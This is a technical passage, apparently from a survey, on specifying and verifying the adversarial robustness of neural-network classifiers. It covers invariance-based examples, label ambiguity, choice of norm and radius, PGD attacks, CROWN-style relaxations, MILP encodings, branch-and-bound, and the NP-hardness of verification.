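The corrupted-instance definition needs only one label per original input, which test sets already include. Under this definition, a constant network fails wherever its constant answer is wrong. The definition is correct in its own right, and not just a substitute for the error-region definition, when the perturbation affects a measurement but not the thing measured. If dirt on a camera lens blurs a stop sign, the right answer is still "stop sign", however a person would label the blurred picture. If somebody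 repaints the sign, the right answer may change, in which case t(x0) is no longer the label to match.

### When the truth changes and the prediction does not

The model with 18 irrelevant bits fails because its prediction stays constant when it should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found the same fault in deep networks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST digit or ImageNet photograph without changing the network's hidden activations. A perturbed input whose true label changes while the model's prediction stays the same is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

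*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up paper, gives an example that needs no experiment, an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of nearly 0.5 per pixel seldom affect the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. But the rounding can also erase a faint 4 drawn over a 1, even if any person could see it, so the prediction stays the same.

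Another example in the same paper has two classes of points, on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A classifier that ignores ten of the 500 coordinates is almost 100% accurate on test data. Increasing those ten coordinates moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output, so a test for changed predictions would miss the error. A point on the outer sphere can also move along that sphere, keeping its true label, until the prediction flips. A test for predictions that stay the same when the true label changes would miss this second error.

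Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the problem on MNIST with human judges. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training images of other digits, slightly rotated, shifted or resized, for a close match. It then moved the test digit towards that match, within a limit on the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

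| Limit on the change | Made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, each by any amount (26 on average) | program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |

The high rate for hand-made images at a limit of 0.4 makes sense, since a black pixel can become mid-grey and a white one can fade to 0.6, so an editor can fade the old strokes and draw new ones nearly as bright.

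Tramèr and colleagues then ran existing models on these images. One had been proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On the hand-made images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was valid but established the wrong property, because the corrupted-instance definition counts the original label as correct even when people no longer accept it.

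Networks trained for robustness agreed with people less often, and agreement fell further when they were trained against larger perturbations. Even a network trained only for changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on the images altered by 0.3 or more. On the program's successful images at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a model designed for robustness, agreed 8% of the time.

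Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a model keeps its accuracy on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up. In-between images therefore hardly occur, and features that have little to do with a digit's shape can predict its label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and it remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Adding rotated and shifted digits during training brought the models closer to the human labels, but models trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

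A limit of 0.4 is extreme, and few current checks use one close to it. On colour photographs, however, problems start at smaller radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 per value made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is below both of these values, but not far below.

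### Counterexamples that a person would accept

At small radii, the problem is more often that the original input was already ambiguous. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show an MNIST zero that also looks like a 6. The verifier's counterexample is a slight variant that the network labels "6", as a reasonable person might. They therefore assign x a set of acceptable labels, and call a counterexample a false positive if the network's label is in that set.

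Labelling thousands of images by hand was impractical, so they used the predictions of other networks, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and generally accepted any label that about 30% of them predicted. They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on three networks per dataset, with radii of 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. By this labelling standard, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

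The researchers checked by hand all 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network at radius 0.03 and found 79 false positives (11.4%), of which the judges had caught only 35. The paper gives this rate as 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts. For one CIFAR-10 network, the researchers found 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples (5.7%).

They also changed the specification to allow any label that the judges accepted for x0. For the same MNIST network and radius, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, but the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993. The network looked only slightly more robust because nearly nine in ten of the original counterexamples were mistakes by human standards too.

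### A ceiling from uncertain labels

If the true label changes within the ball around some inputs, no model can be correct and also keep its prediction constant around all of them. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the true label changes at 0.5. A classifier that switches at 0.5 is always right. But with a radius of 0.05, it gives both labels within the ball around every input between 0.45 and 0.55, so it is robust at only 90% of inputs. Moving the switching point anywhere else between 0.05 and 0.95 adds wrong answers and leaves that share at 90%.

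In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) extend this argument to overlapping classes. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier and is above zero when the same input can have more than one label. Requiring a constant label throughout each ball is like blurring the classes together over a distance ε, and they prove that this blurring can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. They use the Bayes error after blurring to derive an upper bound on certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that the label holds throughout the ball.

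For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, their ceiling on certified accuracy is 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they report rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so if that ceiling is right, most of the possible progress had already happened. On a two-dimensional toy dataset with a known distribution, the ceiling is 85.72% and a trained network reached 84.24%.

The toy result is convincing, but the CIFAR-10 figure depends on an estimate of how densely each class fills a space of 3,072 dimensions. The estimate replaces each known image with a small cloud of probability, which may create overlap between classes that real photographs don't have. In the example above, if no inputs fell between 0.45 and 0.55, the ceiling would be 100%. Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that real classes are well separated, but reply that taking and compressing photographs loses information and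 that human annotators disagree about the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images. That supports some Bayes error, but they estimate it at only 3.1% to 5.2% for the two image datasets. Most of the predicted loss comes from the blurring, and a picture can be ambiguous without being within 2/255 of a picture of something else. The 67.49% figure is therefore an estimate that a better-trained model could well exceed.

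In the same paper, Zhang and Sun tested the error-region definition on overlapping classes. They sampled neighbours of each test input and required the network to predict every neighbour's own label. The CIFAR-10 score fell from 60.12% to 54.26%, and the score on the toy dataset fell from 84.24% to practically zero. Where classes overlap, a large enough sample of neighbours almost always includes one with the other label. The error-region definition needs each input to have a single true label, or a set of acceptable ones as in Afzal and colleagues. Alternatively, a definition can tolerate a small share of exceptions in each ball. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, prove that this never lowers the highest achievable robust accuracy.

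### Choosing the norm and the radius

The norm determines which changes count as equally large. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains an image with one pixel changed from black to white, because changing three colour values from 0 to 1 gives a length of √3, or about 1.73. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes that image. The ℓ∞ norm therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole picture, while the ℓ2 norm also allows stronger changes in a few places.

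If a norm does not match what people see, no choice of radius can correct the mismatch. In an ImageNet example from a 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, one change to a picture of a tennis ball has an ℓ2 length of 24.3 and is barely visible, while another has a length of 23.2 and replaces the ball with a strawberry. Any ℓ2 ball around the original picture that includes the first change also includes the second.

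A perfect distance would place every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because labelling each new input like its nearest labelled example would then always give the right answer. In practice, one has to settle for a distance that works for small changes and keep the radius within that range.

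For a model to be correct and constant in the balls around two inputs with different labels, ε must be less than half the distance between them. Otherwise their midpoint lies in both balls and would need two labels. In the ℓ∞ norm with pixels from 0 to 1, an image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, so at ε = 0.5 no model can be correct and robust at two images of different classes. Even a smaller ε may be too large, because the true label may change well before the midpoint. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier than others to turn into each other, and concluded that a single radius may not suit a whole dataset.

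The radius should be at least as large as the errors that the sensor makes, because a smaller radius leaves out inputs that the system will receive. Rounding brightness to 256 levels changes a value by at most half a level, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sensor's data sheet may state its error.

Many published radii are based on neither consideration. Afzal and colleagues took theirs from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. A shared benchmark makes tools comparable, but its radii reflect what the tools can handle. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) compared the largest MNIST radius in the 2021 competition, 0.05, with the ℓ∞ distances between images of the same digit. For each digit, even the closest pair was much further apart than that. Balls of this size therefore cover small disturbances of known images but not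 the differences between people's handwriting.

A single radius makes even less sense when the inputs have different units. Suppose a controller reads a distance in metres and an angle in degrees. With ε = 1, the check allows an error of one metre and one degree, a pairing that results only from the choice of units. Rescaling both inputs to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because the allowed errors then depend on the width of each range. If the full ranges are 20,000 metres and 360 degrees, ε = 0.01 allows errors of 200 metres and 3.6 degrees. A separate limit ε_i for each input, with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε_i, solves the problem. It turns the ℓ∞ cube into a box whose sides can match the accuracy of each instrument.

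### Regions other than balls

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, give each input value its own lower and upper limit. In a uniform ball, the nearest decision boundary limits how far every input value can change, including values that the model hardly uses. Their system, MaRVeL, looks for a box that it cannot enlarge without admitting a counterexample. A verifier finds the points in each proposed box with the smallest margin, and MaRVeL uses the slope of the margin at those points to determine which sides can still move outwards. If the verifier finds a counterexample, MaRVeL goes back to the last proven box and restricts the sides concerned.

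Across several datasets, the average width of MaRVeL's boxes was 5.1 times that of earlier non-uniform methods, and the search took about 20 times as long. The boxes show which input values the model is sensitive to, but not whether its prediction should be constant inside them, because MaRVeL fits them to the model's own decision boundaries. For example, a model that wrongly ignores part of an image gets a larger box as a result.

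For images, camera motion often matters more than noise. Moving a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ change, but any person would still give it the same label. An alternative is to limit the motion itself, for example to a shift of up to two pixels or a rotation of up to five degrees, and check every image that results. This region has only a few parameters and contains realistic changes that no small ℓ∞ ball includes. Defining it requires a formula for how the image depends on the camera's position. The formula is easy to write for a flat picture, but for a real scene it requires knowing how far away everything is, and it usually leaves out changes in lighting and focus.

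Fog, wear and ageing have no simple formula, but a generative network can learn such changes from examples. It takes x0 and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. Connecting the generator to the classifier gives one larger network, in which the generator maps an ordinary ball around z = 0 to a region of plausible images. A proof over this ball covers only images the generator can produce, so the generator must produce the full variety of real fog. It must also never change the true label.

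Text needs a different approach because a word can't be changed by 0.01. Language models turn sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, so one can embed several paraphrases of a sentence and use the smallest box that contains them as the set of inputs to check. If three paraphrases have the embeddings (0.1, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.6), the box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the second. Its shape reflects real variation in wording, unlike a ball around one sentence's embedding. But most points in the box correspond to no sentence, and a sentence with a different meaning might have an embedding inside it. The method therefore depends on whether the embedding separates sentences with different meanings, which has to be tested.

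Geng and colleagues define the region by which of the network's ReLU units are active, meaning they have a positive input. For each digit, they list the units that are active on at least 99% of its training images and the units that are inactive on at least 99%. These two lists form the digit's activation pattern, and the region contains every input that matches it, however far that input is from any known image. For one network and the digit 1, they used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network labels every matching input "1". The pattern matched 959 (84%) of the 1,135 test images of a 1 and no test images of other digits.

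They also combined patterns with balls, checking only the inputs in a ball that match the pattern. This allowed proofs at a radius of 0.3 for six of seven MNIST images with known counterexamples. On CIFAR-10, they raised the radius from 0.012 to 0.12 and still obtained proofs for three of seven images, though with a looser threshold of 90% and against only one rival class each.

These radii are not comparable with ordinary ones, because the pattern excludes many adversarial inputs from the check. The network still misclassifies those inputs. To benefit from the proof, a system would have to compare every incoming image with the pattern and do something safe when it doesn't match. For the digit 1, 16% of genuine images would fail to match.

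## How is the worst case found or bounded?

Methods bound the worst change in the ball from below, from above, or both. An attack searches the ball for an input that changes the output as much as possible. The change it finds is a lower bound on the worst change, because the model produces it for an input in the ball. A relaxation replaces the network with something simpler whose possible outputs include everything the network can produce in the ball, and usually more. The worst change for this replacement is therefore an upper bound on the worst change for the network. An exact method keeps dividing the problem into easier parts until the two bounds are equal.

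Suppose an attack finds a fall of 0.3 in a score, and a relaxation rules out any fall above 0.8. The drop specification then fails for every tolerance below 0.3 and holds for every tolerance of 0.8 or more. For tolerances in between, we don't know whether it holds.

For the critical radius, the roles are reversed. A counterexample at distance r shows that the critical radius is at most r, and a proof at radius r shows that it is at least r. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared both bounds with the exact value on MNIST networks small enough for the *Reluplex* program. The figures are average ℓ∞ radii over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target:

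| Network | Radius proved by a linear relaxation | Exact critical radius | Radius of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 units each | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers, 20 units each | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |

The attacks came within 4% of the exact radius on one network and 19% on the other, while the relaxation gave a bound 2.5 to 3 times too small. For larger networks, computing the exact radius was infeasible, and the gap between the relaxation and the attacks grew from a factor of 4 with two layers of 1,024 units to a factor of 16 with four layers.

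### Writing the specification as a query

A verifier usually works on the negated specification, checking whether any input in the ball violates the original. In VNN-COMP, each specification file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

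An ℓ∞ ball takes two linear inequalities per input value, x0_i − ε ≤ x_i and x_i ≤ x0_i + ε. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel that is already white can only get darker. The output side depends on the specification:

| Specification | What a counterexample satisfies | Inequalities |
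|---|---|---|
| Drop in output i | f_i(x) < f_i(x0) − δ | 1 |
| ℓ∞ invariance, n outputs | f_i(x) < f_i(x0) − δ or f_i(x) > f_i(x0) + δ, for at least one i | 2n |
| Label, k classes | f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x), for at least one rival j | k − 1 |

f_i(x0) is a constant, computed by running the model once on x0. For both invariance and the label, a violation occurs if any one of the inequalities is true, so a proof has to rule out all of them. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked have five outputs, so invariance requires ruling out ten inequalities, two per output.

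These checks can run on separate machines. At one test point, Katz and colleagues used five machines to cut the time to prove invariance with a tolerance of 0.03 from 38,161 seconds to 9,145. With a tolerance of 0.02, where a counterexample exists, the time fell from 7,548 seconds to 785. Five machines were nearly ten times faster than one in that case, presumably because one of them started on the violated output immediately, while the single machine checked others first.

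To check invariance in the ℓ1 output norm, one can write each absolute value |v| as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), which adds two ReLU units per output and leaves one linear inequality on their sum. The ℓ2 norm involves squares, so methods built on linear inequalities can only approximate it.

To check whether the label can change, bounding the margin f_c − f_j directly can give a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. Suppose f_c = 5h + 1 and f_j = 5h, where h can be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest value of f_c is 1 and the highest value of f_j is 5, so subtracting the separate bounds gives a lower bound of −4 on the margin. But both scores use the same h, so the margin is always 1. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the last layer's weights for class j from those for class c, which makes the margin an output of the network.

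### Softmax outputs

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so a label query doesn't need to include it. With two classes, a limit on confidence is also easy to convert into a limit on the logits, because a confidence of at least t is equivalent to a logit difference of at least ln(t/(1 − t)). The small network from earlier has a score of 1 and a confidence of 0.731 at x0. With a tolerance of 0.12, the confidence must stay at or above 0.611, so the score must stay at or above 0.45, which is again one linear inequality.

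With more classes, write m_j for the margin f_c − f_j over rival j. The confidence in class c is

p_c = 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−m_j) over all rivals j).

This is still a single condition, but it is no longer linear. A simple way to handle it is to prove a lower bound on each margin and put those bounds into the formula. For example, the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give margins of 1.0 and 1.9 and a confidence of 0.66. If a verifier proves that the margins stay above 0.6 and 1.4, the confidence stays above 1/(1 + e^−0.6 + e^−1.4), or about 0.56. This bound is always valid, but it can be lower than the true minimum confidence because the margins may reach their lowest values at different inputs.

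### Searching for a bad input

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences. To make some quantity g(x) as large as possible in an ℓ∞ ball, it goes through these steps:

1. Start at x0 or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the input, which shows how g responds to a small change in each coordinate.
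3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that increases g.
4. Move any coordinate that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value (the projection).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until g stops rising, then try again from another starting point.

Steps 2 to 4 combine into the update x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇g(x))), where Π is the projection. To find the largest drop in a chosen output, the attack sets g to the negative of that output. To test invariance, it tries to raise and lower each output. To test the label, it tries to make each rival class overtake the predicted one. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from x0, which gives the exact solution for a linear model and an approximation for any other.

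PGD can succeed or fail on the small network. The network's score is z = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2·ReLU(x2 − x1), and the ball is the square where both inputs lie between 0.25 and 0.75. At x0 = (0.5, 0.5), two of the ReLU inputs are 0, where the slope of ReLU is undefined. Software usually sets that slope to 0, which makes the gradient of z equal to (1, 1). To lower z with steps of 0.1, PGD moves from x0 to (0.4, 0.4), then to (0.3, 0.3), and then to (0.25, 0.25) after projection onto the square. The score falls from 1 to 0.5, which is the true minimum.

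To raise z from the same start, PGD moves diagonally up to (0.75, 0.75) and gets stuck in that corner, where z = 1.5. The true maximum is 2, at (0.25, 0.75). The attack finds changes in z of at most 0.5 in either direction, so with a tolerance of 0.6 it reports no violation, even though the invariance specification fails. A random start fixes the problem here. At (0.4, 0.6), the gradient is (−1, 3), and two steps from there lead to the true maximum.

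Restarting an attack from more random points makes it less likely to miss the worst case but can't rule that out. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, and none had a much higher loss than the rest. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

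Gradient attacks do seem to miss some adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues used an exact method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, and found adversarial examples for more images than a strong gradient attack did. Gradients can also be useless. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD would never leave its starting point, however fragile the rest of the model might be. Tjeng and colleagues note that several published defences seemed to work only because the attacks used against them failed, and that later attacks broke them.

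A successful attack is far more informative, because anyone can run the input through the model and confirm the violation, however the attacker found it.

### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation tracks only the lowest and highest values each unit could take. The lowest value of a weighted sum combines the lowest values of inputs with positive weights and the highest values of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0.

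In the small network, x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The hidden units are therefore in the ranges

h1 from 0.5 to 1.5, h2 from 0 to 0.5, h3 from 0 to 0.5.

Since z = h1 − h2 + 2·h3, its lower bound is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. This bound doesn't prove the label specification, because a tie at z = 0 counts as a failure, and it doesn't rule out a drop of 1.

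The true minimum is 0.5. The interval bound is lower because it combines h1 = 0.5 with h2 = 0.5, which can't occur together. When h1 is 0.5, both inputs must be 0.25, which makes h2 0, and when h2 is 0.5, the input must be (0.75, 0.25), which makes h1 1. Each range is exact on its own, so the error comes entirely from treating the units as independent when they share inputs. In a deep network, the same error arises at every layer.

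### Linear relaxation

Lines can keep track of some of those shared inputs. Let s be the value that enters a ReLU, and let l and u be lower and upper bounds on s over the ball. If l ≥ 0, the unit just passes s on, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. It is linear in both cases. A unit with l < 0 < u is called unstable, and only unstable units need an approximation. CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, places each one between two lines:

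a·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope a from 0 to 1.

To bound an output from below, CROWN works backwards from it. Where a unit has a positive weight, it substitutes the lower line, and where the weight is negative, it substitutes the upper one. In the small network, h1 is always active, so it equals x1 + x2. The weight of h2 is −1, which calls for the upper line, 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.25. The weight of h3 is 2, which calls for the lower line, and a slope of 0 makes that line simply 0. Together,

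z ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.25 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25.

The right-hand side is linear, so we can compute its minimum directly from the dual norm. It equals 0.75 at x0, and the dual norm of (0.5, 1.5) is 2, so it can fall by at most 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which gives z ≥ 0.25. This proves the label specification, which intervals could not. But z is 1 at x0, so the bound still allows a drop of 0.75. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.6, so the drop specification remains unproven.

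Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter than others. For h3, any slope up to 0.25 gives a bound of 0.25. Fast-Lin, the earlier method from Weng and colleagues, uses a slope of u/(u − l), which is 0.5 here and gives a bound of 0, the same as intervals do. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. For h3, slopes 0 and 1 tie, and their rule then picks 1, which gives a bound of −0.5. A line that fits one unit well can therefore be a poor choice for the whole network. Still, their rule usually helped on networks with 1,024 units per layer, raising the radii they could prove by 19% to 26% over Fast-Lin. More recent tools adjust the slopes by gradient ascent until the final bound stops improving.

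No choice of slope improves on 0.25 in this example. Even a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear inequalities) that uses the lines s and 0 together as lower limits on each ReLU gives 0.25. It reaches that value at (0.25, 0.25) by setting h2 to 0.25, which the upper line permits although the real h2 is 0 there. On larger networks, linear programs usually give somewhat tighter bounds than Fast-Lin but take much longer. For a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, Weng and colleagues proved an average radius of 0.031 in 0.16 seconds with Fast-Lin, and 0.034 in 21 seconds with linear programming.

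In a deeper network, each layer's lines depend on that layer's bounds l and u, so the method works layer by layer. Looser bounds put the lines further apart, which loosens the next layer's bounds. For m layers of n units, the total work grows in proportion to m²n³.

CROWN also covers smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. When the input range lies on one side of zero, one bounding line can touch the curve and the other can join its end points over that range. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sigmoid network with two hidden layers in which one output ranges from 0.127 to 0.392. The linear relaxation gives 0.039 to 0.495, a range 72% wider. If such a bound fails to prove robustness, the verifier reports "unknown", because the network may be fragile or the bound may be loose.

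### Lipschitz bounds

Another approach is to find a Lipschitz constant L that holds throughout the ball. The score then changes by at most εL, and the label stays the same for every perturbation in the ball smaller than the margin divided by L. For a ReLU network, the smallest valid L is the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball.

The crudest estimate of L multiplies the layers' largest stretching factors. The small network's first layer can stretch an ℓ∞ change by 2 and its output layer by 4, so the estimate is 8 and the bound on z is 1 − 0.25 × 8 = −1. Fast-Lip, also from Weng and colleagues, bounds each partial derivative by working out which units might be active. The partial derivative in x1 lies between −2 and 1 and the one in x2 between 1 and 4, so the estimate is 2 + 4 = 6 and the bound is −0.5. The true value of L is 4, because h2 and h3 are never active at the same time.

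Even the true Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound of only 0, because z can rise by 1 in this ball but fall by only 0.5, and L must cover the larger change. A Lipschitz constant bounds increases and decreases equally, so it is better suited to checking invariance than to bounding a one-sided drop.

Multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives much weaker guarantees as networks get deeper. For MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, Weng and colleagues used this method to prove an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026 with two layers but only 0.00001 with four. Fast-Lip gave average radii of 0.025 and 0.0026 for the same networks. Its radii were usually smaller than Fast-Lin's, but for ℓ1 perturbations of the two-layer network its average radius was larger, at 5.1 against 3.9.

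### Exact answers with on/off variables

An exact method has to represent the bend in each unstable ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues do this with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. If s is the input of the unit and h its output, they require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ s − l·(1 − b).

If b = 1, the last condition becomes h ≤ s, so h must equal s. If b = 0, h must be 0, and s can't be positive. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and they are linear except for the requirement that b be 0 or 1. A general-purpose mixed-integer linear programming solver can then search for a counterexample or prove that none exists. If b could take any value between 0 and 1, the same conditions would describe the linear relaxation above.

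Units that are always on or always off in the ball need no such variable, so tight bounds l and u save the solver a lot of work. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds and compute slower, tighter ones only for units that the intervals don't show to be always on or always off. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, their program took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed l and u over all possible images instead of those in the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds, and the number of subproblems examined rose from about 2 to 650. For one classifier at that radius, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest.

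The encoding works only for piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU and max-pooling. A sigmoid or softmax inside the network would need an approximation.

### Branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers now organise the search themselves and use a fast relaxation for each part. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the basic procedure, called branch-and-bound:

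1. Compute a lower bound on the margin, or on whatever quantity must stay positive.
2. If the bound is positive, this part of the problem is finished.
3. If not, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two parts, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is negative.
4. Repeat for each part.

The specification holds once every part has a positive bound. Each split makes one more ReLU linear in each part, which reduces the possible error in the approximation. If every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear in that part and a linear program gives an exact answer, so the procedure always finishes, given enough time. However, n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^n parts. Verifiers usually run an attack as well, because one confirmed counterexample ends the search.

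In the small network, one split on the sign of x1 − x2 is enough. Where x1 ≥ x2, h2 equals x1 − x2 and h3 is 0, so

z = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2,

which is at least 0.5 because x2 is at least 0.25. Where x1 < x2, h2 is 0 and h3 equals x2 − x1, so

z = (x1 + x2) + 2·(x2 − x1) = 3·x2 − x1.

Since x1 is less than x2 here, this is more than 2·x2, and again z is at least 0.5. The score can't fall by more than 0.5 anywhere in the ball, which proves the drop specification with tolerance 0.6. The corner (0.25, 0.25) attains the bound, so 0.5 is the exact minimum.

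The second half of that proof used the condition x1 < x2. Without it, the minimum of 3·x2 − x1 over the whole square is 0, at (0.75, 0.25), which is in the other half. The bound after the split would then have been lower than the 0.25 that the relaxation gave before the split.

Keeping the condition is easy in a linear program but not in CROWN, which only minimises over the ball. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding the condition to the formula with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the half where x1 − x2 is negative, β·(x1 − x2) is never positive, so

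z ≥ 3·x2 − x1 + β·(x1 − x2).

Minimising the right-hand side over the whole square now gives a valid bound for any β ≥ 0. The bound is 0 for β = 0 and 0.25 for β = 0.5. For β = 1, the formula becomes 2·x2 and the bound is the exact value, 0.5. The program searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent on graphics processors. This made branch-and-bound up to a thousand times faster than with linear programs, and the method became the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining parts is still valid.

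A split usually tightens the bound, but it may not when the program also readjusts the slopes. Ren and colleagues recorded the searches of α,β-CROWN on five networks and found that between 96.6% and 99.9% of splits left the bound at least as high as before. Their program uses this pattern by splitting on several ReLUs at once, then searching for the point along each branch where the bound turns positive. It reduced average running time by 17% to 30%.

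A verifier can also save time by checking several test inputs together. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, group balls that activate similar units and verify each group together from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, they remove the ball that seems responsible and check it separately. On average, this was 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one at a time.

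### How hard the problem is

*Reluplex* proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies all of a given list of linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but a fast general algorithm for finding them would also solve every other problem with quickly checked solutions. Here, checking a proposed input means running the network on it once.

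The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "x1 or not-x2 or x3", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) makes every clause true. A network can compute "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms).

This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With n clauses, the total reaches n only if every clause is true.

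Network inputs can also be fractions, so the proof must exclude them. The printed constraint, which requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε, doesn't do this, because every x from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The proof can be repaired using x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the network subtracts this distance for every variable from the clause total, the result reaches n only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The repaired network has a single output, and its inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. Even deciding whether one output can rise to a given level is therefore as hard as 3-SAT.

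Approximating the critical radius can also be hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the network's size can always find a lower bound on the ℓ1 critical radius of a ReLU network within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The theorem covers only the ℓ1 norm. It also explains why fast methods such as CROWN do not guarantee how close their bounds are.

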